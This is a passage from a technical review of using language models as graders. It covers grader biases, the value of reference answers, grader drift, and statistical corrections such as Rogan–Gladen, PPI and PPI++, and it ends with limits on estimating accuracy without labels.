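| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting had the largest effect for most graders. Four of the five models chose the formatted text 73% to 97% of the time, but two human annotators chose it only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. This suggests that the models favored formatting more than its benefit to readers would justify.

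When the longer response added words but no new facts, as in the table, three models chose it more often than the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter one slightly more often. When the longer response was more complete, all five models chose it at least 88% of the time.

The evidence on position bias is mixed. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict on two similar answers in both orders only 65% of the time. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in newer models and called it negligible, but this test used pairs of identical responses, which are easy to recognize as ties. When the two responses differed, some of the newer models still reversed their verdicts when the order was swapped.

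Self-preference is harder to measure, because a grader that prefers its own developer's models may be right that they are better. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 65.7% of the time overall, but less often when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. In *sudo L7*, the grader's developer also made two of the models tested. Both finished below the top three, so any self-preference didn't lift them into the top places.

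Soumik compared nine ways of reducing these biases. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced Claude Sonnet 4's formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49. The best overall method combined this analysis with a rubric and ran each comparison in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71%, the highest figure in the study. It made almost no difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

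Some remedies reduce accuracy when used in the wrong setting. A common one is to run each comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict. On a test in which one response is always clearly better, this lowered the accuracy of all five graders by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because a tie was never the right answer. Where formatting doesn't matter to the evaluation, removing it from both responses before grading is simpler.

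### Grading questions the grader can't answer

Even without these biases, a grader may not know the right answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studied how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected the 15 reference answers, written by GPT-4, that were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

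Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people labeled each response as correct, incorrect or not sure, and a response counted as incorrect if any part was wrong. All three gave the same definite label for 54% of the responses. The researchers discarded the 14% that had no clear verdict.

Five of the models then served as graders. In one test, each grader saw one correct and one incorrect response and had to choose the correct one. It did this with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer. The researchers split the results by whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself. Here are the kappas with the human labels for three of the graders:

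| Grader | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, every grader did much worse on questions it had answered incorrectly, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. Giving the graders a human-written reference answer removed most of this gap.

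One of the finance questions shows why a reference answer helps a grader. A company leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023, and pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to find the expense for 2023. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. A grader that confuses the expense with the cash paid will calculate $3,000 and reject the correct response. With the reference answer in the prompt, the grader only has to check that the response also gives $7,875.

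A weaker model with a good reference answer can grade better than a stronger one that has none. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 68%. But when both graded the same responses, Qwen with human-written reference answers agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without them.

The reference has to be right, though. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average kappa across graders was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with none. It fell to 0.21 when Krumdick and colleagues edited the references to be wrong. With references that GPT-4o had written and people had checked, it was 0.61, so experts can save time by checking model-written answers. But models graded their own responses more leniently when their own answers were used as references.

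The human annotators labeled the responses using the same reference answers as the model graders. A mistake in a reference could have misled both, and their shared error would have counted as agreement. This may exaggerate the benefit of references somewhat, but it can't easily explain why graders without references did so much worse on the questions they had failed to answer correctly themselves.

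The main difference between grading in training and grading in deployment is that stored answers are often available in training. Many models are good enough to grade when they have those answers. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gave 54 models the reference answers to 1,994 questions, and 27 of the models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

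After release, the grader usually has no reference answer and has to rely on its own knowledge. If it is about as capable as the model it grades, it is likely to fail on many of the same questions. Suppose a deployed model answers 90% of its questions correctly, and the grader judges those answers perfectly but can only guess on the other 10%. It will pass half of the wrong answers, so the measured accuracy will be 95% and the measured error rate will be half the true rate.

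Newer models can answer far more questions than the models in this study, so they can also reliably grade more answers. But developers also use newer models for harder work, and the errors will tend to be on the requests that are hardest to grade.

### Consistent graders and aging graders

Developers sometimes check a grader by running it several times on the same responses. This measures how stable its verdicts are, but a grader can make the same mistake every time.

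In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small models score 300 responses from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score three times in a row for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively, with the average human score. LLaMA was less accurate despite being more consistent, and its scores were 23 points too high on average.

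The responses came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and the graders were small, so these correlations are weak evidence of how accurate the best graders are now. They do show that stability and accuracy need separate tests. *Rubricon* (2026) is a better example because it tested both. It found that GPT-5 mini repeated 97.2% of its verdicts, and it also compared the verdicts with expert labels on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs.

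Even a grader that passes such a test may become less accurate as the models it grades improve. Some developers fine-tune a model to grade, using examples of correct and incorrect responses. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained graders on math answers from weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The graders were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

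Part of this drop could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any grader to catch. The researchers therefore also trained graders on answers from the stronger models and tested both versions on the same responses. The updated graders did better in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training data was part of the problem. Nearly all the graders also did worse on questions not in their training data, in one case by 10.2 points.

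Retraining or replacing a grader fixes some of this but makes it harder to compare results over time. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, on criteria written for a single conversation, but stricter on general criteria that apply to many, so subtracting one constant from every score can't correct both errors. A developer who changes graders should regrade some old responses with the new grader. Trusted labels can help correct a grader's bias, but there is a proven limit to how much labeling a grader can save.

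### What can take the place of a reference answer?

Grading after release is less hopeless than the results of *No Free Labels* may suggest, because a grader in a live product can often see more than the question and the reply. It can read the documents that the model used, run code, or check the reply against the company's written policy. Each of these can supply part of a reference answer, though not a full one.

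*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the cost. A grader that was given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same grader was also given the passages, it found that one of them listed a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

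The researchers repeated this kind of comparison on 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims not flagged. Random guessing would score 0.5. Three graders scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more changed the score far less than providing the document did.

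Showing a grader a reference answer can make it less accurate when other answers are also acceptable. On news summaries, the grader's balanced accuracy fell from 0.77 when it saw the original article to 0.62 when it also saw a good human-written summary, because it started to flag true sentences that the human summary had left out. On questions with one correct answer, adding the reference improved the results.

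A detailed rubric can also contain part of the answer. The item "states that the maximum is 4 grams a day" gives the grader the correct dose, without which it couldn't reliably apply the item "states the maximum dose". In *RubricsTree* (2026), grading with a system of detailed rubrics for health assistants agreed with six experts at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.43 for grading by general principles. But someone has to write the specific facts into the rubric, and nobody has done this for a question that a user has just asked.

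The tests so far support a limited version of the optimistic view. Kumar and colleagues' grader improved very little with long documents, from 0.69 to 0.70. Of the 81 detailed predictions they tested, 50 went in the expected direction, but only 32 met the standard they had set in advance. A grader that compares a reply with a document checks only whether the two agree, so a false reply can pass if the document is out of date.

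Even with the right document, a grader may not be accurate enough to find rare errors. Suppose it flags 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 15% of supported ones, which is about the level in the test of 1,100 claims, half of which were unsupported. If only 50 out of 1,000 claims in live traffic are unsupported, the grader will correctly flag 35 of them and wrongly flag about 143 supported claims. Four out of five flags would be wrong, and the measured error rate would be about 18% when the true rate is 5%.

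## How many true labels are needed to correct a model grader?

A grader that reports an 18% error rate when the true rate is 5% can still be useful if the evaluator knows how far off it is. The evaluator can estimate this from an audit sample, a random sample of outputs that each get a label from the grader and a trusted label. Trusted labels are expensive, so the evaluator needs to know how many of them the grader can save.

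### High agreement doesn't prevent bias

Developers usually justify a grader by how often it agrees with people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that high agreement does little to guarantee a correct ranking of models. If a grader agrees with the truth on 85% of each model's outputs, its errors could all be false passes for one model and all be false failures for another. The first model's score would be 15 points too high and the second's 15 points too low, so the grader is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by a few points at most. Ranking them reliably from the grader's scores alone would take more than 99% agreement for every model.

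A grader's bias can change the ranking of models only if it differs between them. In the worst case, the grader scores weaker models too high and better ones too low, which reverses the ranking.

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the grader marks each response by comparing it with the grader's own answer. The grader answers 70 questions correctly, and models A and B also get those 70 right. Of the remaining 30, A gets 10 right and B gets 20.

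| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 80 | 90 |
| Passes on the 70 questions the grader gets right | 70 | 70 |
| Passes on the 30 questions the grader gets wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Score from the grader | 90 | 80 |

The grader is wrong on the last 30 questions, so it fails models that answer them correctly and passes models that make the same mistake it does. Each extra question that B gets right therefore lowers its score by a point. Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens on two-option questions with any set of models that are right wherever the grader is right.

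With more options, two wrong answers can differ, so the reversal is usually only partial. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama gets 79% of the test right, but the resulting ranking was badly out of order. The assumption that better models get right whatever weaker ones do is also fairly realistic. They cite a 2020 paper by Mania and Sra, which found that it mostly holds for classifiers on real data.

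### Correcting the pass rate with an audit

A set of legal questions provides real numbers to work with. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, built a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety regulations, partly from questions that the National Fire Agency had answered officially. GPT-4o answered the questions and also graded the answers. Two of the researchers then rated GPT-4o's answers themselves, with these results:

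| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader passed 62.1% of the answers, while people accepted 72.0%, so the grader's figure is 9.9 points too low. The two agreed on 88.3% of the answers, and in nearly all the disagreements the grader rejected an answer that people accepted. This was partly because it tended to reject answers that gave more detail than the official one.

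One way to correct the figure is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It needs two rates from the audit: the share of correct answers that the grader passes (*q*₁) and the share of incorrect answers that it fails (*q*₀).

*q*₁ = 61.2/72.0 = 0.850

*q*₀ = 27.1/28.0 = 0.968

If θ is the true accuracy, the grader's pass rate *p* consists of correct answers that it passes and incorrect answers that it passes by mistake:

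*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the estimator:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

For the fire-safety answers, this gives 0.589/0.818 = 0.72. The result necessarily matches the human figure because the rates come from the same answers. The denominator is *J*, which also measured the advantage of a right response in training. When *J* is small, the formula magnifies any error in the two rates.

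The correction can also be sensitive to small errors in the grader's measured rates when the thing being measured is rare. The 18% in the opening example came from a claim-checking grader that flags 70% of unsupported claims and 15% of supported ones. With those rates, the formula recovers the true share of unsupported claims, 5%. But if the audit had found that the grader flags 16% of supported claims, the estimate would have been 3.2%.

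Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is simpler. It takes the grader's average score on a large set of outputs and subtracts the grader's average error in the audit:

θ = grader's pass rate − average of (grader's score − true score)

Here that is 62.1% − (−9.9%) = 72.0%. PPI doesn't need to separate false passes from false failures, and it also works for scores that aren't yes or no.

### Why an old audit can mislead

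Suppose that a month later the grader passes only 50% of the answers to new questions, and nobody has labeled any of them. The two corrections, using the old audit, now disagree:

Rogan–Gladen: (0.500 + 0.968 − 1)/0.818 = 57.2%

PPI: 50.0% + 9.9% = 59.9%

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the grader still passes 85.0% of correct answers and still fails 96.8% of incorrect ones. If fewer answers are correct, the grader has fewer to reject by mistake, so its average error shrinks from −9.9 points to −7.2. PPI with the old audit assumes that the average error is still −9.9 points. If only the share of correct answers has changed, the Rogan–Gladen assumption is the correct one.

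But the grader's behavior may have changed too. Perhaps the new answers are more detailed, and the grader now passes only 68% of the correct ones. It would then pass 50% of all answers even if the true accuracy were still 72%. No formula can distinguish these situations from the pass rate alone.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is unbiased whether or not the grader has changed, provided that it uses a fresh audit of a random sample of the new answers. The audit measures the grader's current error directly. Cases that users happen to report can't replace it, because they aren't a random sample.

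Using an audit of one model to correct another model's grades is just as risky, because the grader's errors can differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The grader, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning but not its final answer. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but its accuracy according to the raw grades was 12.7 points lower.

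Fiedler then applied Rogan–Gladen to both models using the grader's error rates from an audit of Qwen alone, as a developer might do to save labels. The corrected difference was −33.0 points, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. This was much further from the true difference than the uncorrected estimate, which was already wrong.

This happened because the grader passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. When two models share the same rates, the estimated difference is the raw difference divided by *J*. Dividing by Qwen's *J* of 0.38 more than doubled the error, from 17.5 points to 37.8. An audit of each model, with the same total number of labels and a tuned version of PPI, got the direction right, but its estimate of +14.9 points was too high and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) narrowly excluded the true value.

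Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference before sharing an audit between them. A shared audit can still mislead when the difference is small. On math questions, the two models' values of *J* weren't clearly different, but the shared audit produced a confident estimate of a −8.9-point gap between models that were practically tied.

### Tuning the correction

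PPI has a weakness even with a perfectly good audit. If the grader is poor, subtracting its estimated error can add more noise than its grades remove. The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the audit labels and uses the grader only to adjust for luck in the draw:

θ = share correct in the audit + λ × (grader's pass rate on the other outputs − its pass rate in the audit)

Suppose people accept 76% of the answers in a small audit, and the grader passes 66% of those same answers. If the grader passes only 62% of the answers outside the audit, the audit probably contains a slightly higher share of good answers than the rest. With λ = 0.7, the estimate falls by 0.7 times the 4-point difference, or 2.8 points, to 73.2%.

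With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. When the set of graded outputs is very large, the best λ is the covariance of the grader's scores and the true scores, divided by the variance of the grader's scores. For the fire-safety grader, the best λ is 0.70. The evaluator has to estimate λ, but a worthless grader gets a λ near zero and does little harm.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the variances of the three methods for yes-or-no scores. They prove that in large samples Rogan–Gladen is never more precise than PPI, and is equally precise only if the grader is perfect. PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as either, and no other method in the same broad class is more precise.

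The formulas show how much the choice can matter. Here is what 100 random audit labels are worth for two of the graders above, if graded outputs are unlimited:

| Method | Fire-safety grader | Claim-checking grader |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 100 labels | 100 labels |
| Rogan–Gladen | 134 | 11 |
| PPI | 188 | 34 |
| PPI++ | 234 | 111 |

With 100 labels and any number of grades from the claim-checking grader, Rogan–Gladen gives a less precise estimate than 11 labels alone. PPI++ benefits slightly from the grader. The main reason to use Rogan–Gladen is that the grader error rates it relies on can sometimes be reused in another setting, but Fiedler found the method most dangerous when they are reused this way.

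Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two anonymous models. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. They used about 41 to 49 of the votes in each comparison as the audit. In three of the six combinations of rival and grader, intervals based on the raw grades missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

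The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is wide enough to give almost no information. With the same number of human votes and no grader, the usual formula gives intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so these weak graders, whose *J* ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, did not visibly help.

### The factor-of-two limit

The 234 in the table comes from a simple formula. Let ρ be the correlation between the grader's scores and the true scores. With unlimited graded outputs, each label in a random audit is worth

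1/(1 − ρ²)

labels without the grader. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method based on the same yes-or-no scores can do better. For the fire-safety grader, ρ is 0.757 and ρ² is 0.573, so the factor is 1/0.427, or about 2.3.

An evaluator can use it to plan an audit. Estimating the accuracy of the fire-safety answers to within 3 points with 95% confidence takes about 860 labels without the grader and 370 with it. Estimating it to within 1 point takes about 7,700 labels without the grader and 3,300 with it. The grader saves more than half of the labels in both cases, but the 1-point margin still requires thousands.

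A grader's rate of agreement with the true labels is a poor guide to how much it reduces the number of true labels needed. If a model is right 90% of the time and a grader passes 90% of its responses at random, the grader agrees with the true labels 82% of the time and its average error is zero. But the correlation ρ between its scores and the true labels is also zero, so using the grader doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

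The main theorem in Dorner's paper covers graders no more accurate than the model they grade. If such a grader agrees with the truth at least half the time, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the factor can't exceed 2.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong. A grader that is no more accurate than the model also makes at least 100 mistakes. At best, it rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. Every answer it passes is then right, but only half of those it rejects are wrong. This grader reduces the number of true labels needed by a factor of 1.8, and the factor approaches 2 only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. If a grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε, so cutting the number of labels by 90% requires a grader with at most one-fifth of the model's errors.

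The fire-safety grader's factor of 2.3 doesn't contradict the theorem, because the grader was more accurate than the model it graded. It agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, while only 72.0% of the answers were correct. The grader and the model were both GPT-4o, but the grading prompt included the official answer, which the model didn't see when answering. On a question the fire agency has never answered, the grader would lose this advantage, and the factor-of-two limit would probably apply again.

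Dorner and colleagues measured the factor on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. It stayed below 2 except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often far below 2. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but it was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

Current graders are far more accurate than these older ones. The limit remains when graders and the models they grade both improve, because the theorem concerns the grader's accuracy relative to the model's. The exceptions are tasks that are much easier to check than to do, and cases where a stronger model can grade a cheaper one. The limit also applies to people, so labels from crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model save no more expert labels than an equally inaccurate model grader would.

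### Adding more grades has a low ceiling

Evaluators can get most of the benefit from a moderate number of graded answers. For the fire-safety grader, 10 graded answers per audit label give a factor of 2.09, and 100 give 2.31, compared with 2.34 for an unlimited supply.

Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found the same ceiling in product search. The measure was the share of the top four results that were relevant. With 30 human-labeled searches, its standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 searches graded by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced this to 3.50 and cost $946. Having people label about 18 more searches would have had the same effect. Adding only 3,000 graded searches reduced the error nearly as much, and would have cost about $47 at the same price per search.

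Even a modest gain can be enough for a decision. Divekar, who works at Amazon, ranked three versions of a live search system using 8,400 model grades and 100 human labels, which took two hours of expert time. The raw grades were too high for all three versions and couldn't separate them, but the corrected estimates gave an order that a trial with real customers confirmed. This shows that a small audit can be practical in a working product, though one success doesn't establish how often the method picks the right version.

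### Getting more from each label

The factor-of-two limit applies to unbiased estimates of one overall average, with labels drawn at random. Several methods published in 2026 try to save more labels by changing one of these conditions.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the grader's two error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range. The range comes from the audit and is normally a 75% credible interval for each rate. This restriction introduces a little bias, but it prevents a few unrepresentative labels from pushing the estimate toward implausible error rates for the grader.

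On tests with toxic comments and unsafe responses, the restriction reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Applying it separately to outputs grouped by the grader's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. If the range excludes the true rates, however, the resulting bias doesn't go away as the evaluator collects more grades. When failures are rare, the false alarm rate is the most important one to get right.

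Developers often want to know a model's accuracy on each topic, since it may be good at algebra and bad at geometry, but a few hundred labels leave few for each topic. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, estimate accuracy by type of input, such as a problem's difficulty or a school grade. For every item they collect six auxiliary signals, including a grader's score, comparisons with other models' answers and the model's stated confidence. Their method then corrects the estimate as PPI++ does, but gives each signal its own weight, which can vary by type of input. The model's confidence, for example, might be informative only on easy problems.

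The experiments covered three models on eight benchmarks, with labels for 50, 100 or 200 of 500 items. Overall, the method's mean squared error was 5.5 times smaller than with labels alone. With the next best method, it was 2.6 times smaller.

These numbers come from favorable conditions. The grader, Claude Opus 4.6, was much stronger than the models it graded, which included Claude Haiku 3 and Ministral 3B. The study also measured error against accuracy on the same 500 items rather than on the wider population of such questions. For the wider population, the gain is at most 2.5 by the study's own formula when 200 of the 500 items have labels, because the 500 items are a sample.

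An evaluator can also choose which outputs to label. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) consider a developer who has updated a model and needs to know whether its accuracy improved, got worse or stayed the same within some tolerance. Each prompt scores 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does and 0 otherwise. If both versions give the same final answer, the score is 0 and the evaluator doesn't need to label that answer.

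The developer labels one prompt at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is conclusive. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every label would produce too many false alarms, so the method treats each label as a bet against a claim such as "the update is no better than the tolerance". The stake starts at 1. If the claim is true, the stake is unlikely ever to grow large, so the developer rejects the claim when the stake reaches 40. This keeps the chance of a wrong decision at 5% or less, no matter when the labeling stops.

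Standard methods concentrate labels on prompts where the grader is uncertain, because this minimizes the variance of the estimate. Zhou and colleagues show that this can slow the accumulation of evidence. To keep the estimate unbiased, these methods give more weight to a label if its prompt had a low chance of selection. Suppose the grader assigns a 99% probability that only the new version got a prompt right, and the method labels such prompts at one-twentieth of the average rate. If only the old version was right, that single label would count for about −40. The bets have to be small enough to withstand such a label, so evidence builds up slowly even if one never appears.

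Their method therefore gives each prompt a chance of being labeled that is at least proportional to how far its result could fall below the grader's prediction. In simulations and on two sets of real model comparisons, it needed fewer labels than every alternative they tried. The variance-minimizing method needed more labels as the grader's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

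## Can accuracy be estimated with no labels at all?

Correcting a grader requires someone to label an audit sample. A developer with no trusted labels still has the users' requests, the model's replies and the model's confidence in each reply, but these don't determine accuracy.

Suppose a store's assistant answers 1,000 questions about returns and gets 800 right. If the store had changed its return policy the day before, only 550 of the same answers might be right. The questions, answers and confidences are identical in both cases, but the accuracy is 80% in one and 55% in the other. Any formula that uses only these data gives the same estimate for both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

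*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new inputs without assumptions that fix how likely each label is for each input, even with perfect knowledge of the labeled test population and the new inputs. So no single method works for every kind of distribution shift.

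Two reasonable assumptions can give quite different estimates of accuracy. Suppose a classifier flags a message as urgent if it contains an exclamation mark. Half the test messages are urgent, and an exclamation mark appears in 90% of the urgent ones and 30% of the others, so the classifier is 80% accurate on the test data. In live traffic, the share of messages with an exclamation mark falls from 60% to 36%.

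- Perhaps an exclamation mark means the same as before. A message with one is still urgent 75% of the time, and a message without one is still not urgent 87.5% of the time. The accuracy is then 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.
- Perhaps people write urgent and ordinary messages the same way as before. Then only 10% of the live messages are urgent, and the accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.

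The live messages fit both assumptions equally well.

### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

The simplest method is to average the model's confidence over the live answers. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels. The confidence can come from the model's token probabilities, or the developer can ask the model for a number.

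Models often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. Agents on long tasks can be much more overconfident. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence was 77% halfway through a task and 65% at the end, but the success rate was 31%.

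Better models don't reliably fix this. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, compared with 0.48 for the other models. But a model with a correlation that high can still overstate its confidence by 15 points on every question, which would make the estimated accuracy 15 points too high.

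Fine-tuning can also damage calibration. In *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), the calibration error on MMLU was 2.6 points for the base version of Qwen3-8B and 17.5 for the instruction-tuned version. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 1.2 to 28.6. Two corrections that need no labels reduced these errors. One brought Qwen down to 4.8 points and Llama to 14.2, and the other brought Qwen to 8.1 and Llama to 3.4. Without labels, a developer could not have told which correction was better for each model.

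Thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, doesn't need calibrated confidences. The developer starts with a labeled test set on which the model is, say, 80% accurate, and finds the threshold that 80% of the model's confidences exceed. If the threshold is 0.9 and only 65% of the live answers exceed it, the estimated live accuracy is 65%. The method assumes that the share of answers above this threshold still matches the accuracy after the inputs change. In the store example, the confidences stay the same, so the estimate stays at 80%.

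Garg and colleagues tested the method mostly on image classifiers. On natural variations of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. When the new photos came from subgroups missing from the training data, its error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets. Developers probably need a good estimate most when inputs are unfamiliar.

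Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) ran the best recent test on language models in *Entropy Sentinel*. They measured how spread out the model's token probabilities were throughout each answer. They trained a small classifier on labeled answers to predict correctness from these measurements, then averaged its predictions over a whole benchmark to estimate accuracy. Using labels from one easy and one very hard math benchmark, they estimated the accuracy of nine models on eight other math and science benchmarks. The average error ranged from 3 points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. Applying a threshold to a single measurement worked about as well.

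They then tried the method on real user prompts in 11 categories, using scores from GPT-5.4 mini as ground truth. For four of the nine models, the estimates for new categories had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the grader's scores. For Ministral 3 3B the correlation was −0.22, although it had been 0.98 on the benchmarks. A developer would therefore need some graded conversations to find out whether the method works for a particular model. Even when it works, it reproduces the grader's scores, including any bias in them.

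### What agreement between two models shows

Another approach is to give the same questions to two models and count how often they agree. Suppose each model is right on 80% of a set of yes/no questions, and both are wrong on 10%:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First model right** | 70% | 10% |
| **First model wrong** | 10% | 10% |

They agree on 80% of the questions, and the developer can see this without labels. To turn it into an accuracy, the developer might assume that the models are equally accurate and make independent errors. If each has accuracy *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

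*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.80

The solutions are 0.89 and 0.11. If we assume that the models do better than chance, their estimated accuracy is 89%, which is 9 points too high. The estimate is further off for the answers on which the models agree. Under the same assumption, 98% of those answers should be right, but the real figure is 70/80 = 87.5%.

If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 4% of the questions and agree on 68%. The other 12 percentage points of agreement come from shared errors, which look like evidence of accuracy.

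Without the independence assumption, the agreement rate shows only that the two models' average accuracy is between 10% and 90%. Exactly one model is right on the 20% of questions where they differ, which contributes 10 percentage points to the average. On the other 80%, both could be right or both could be wrong, which contributes anywhere from 0 to 80 points.

A third model removes the need to assume equal accuracy. If *a*₁₂ is the rate at which models 1 and 2 agree, and errors are independent, then

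(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1)/(2*a*₂₃ − 1)

With agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62%, the right side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so *p*₁ is 90%. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a more general method that estimates each annotator's pattern of errors. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that language models violate the method's independence assumption because they share training data.

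*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) proves that under certain conditions a developer can recover each model's reliability solely from how the models agree with each other. Its account of how answers arise assumes that a model that misses the right answer is equally likely to pick any of the wrong ones. Real models' errors are far from evenly spread. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

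Using models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so the correlation may increase as models improve.

### How much shared error can a developer detect?

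The size of the problem depends on the models' error rates and on how strongly their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the identity

both wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In the example above, 0.10 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so ρ is 0.375. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge false claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their text outputs. With that value, two models that are each 80% accurate would agree on 76% of the questions, and the estimate would be 86% instead of 89%.

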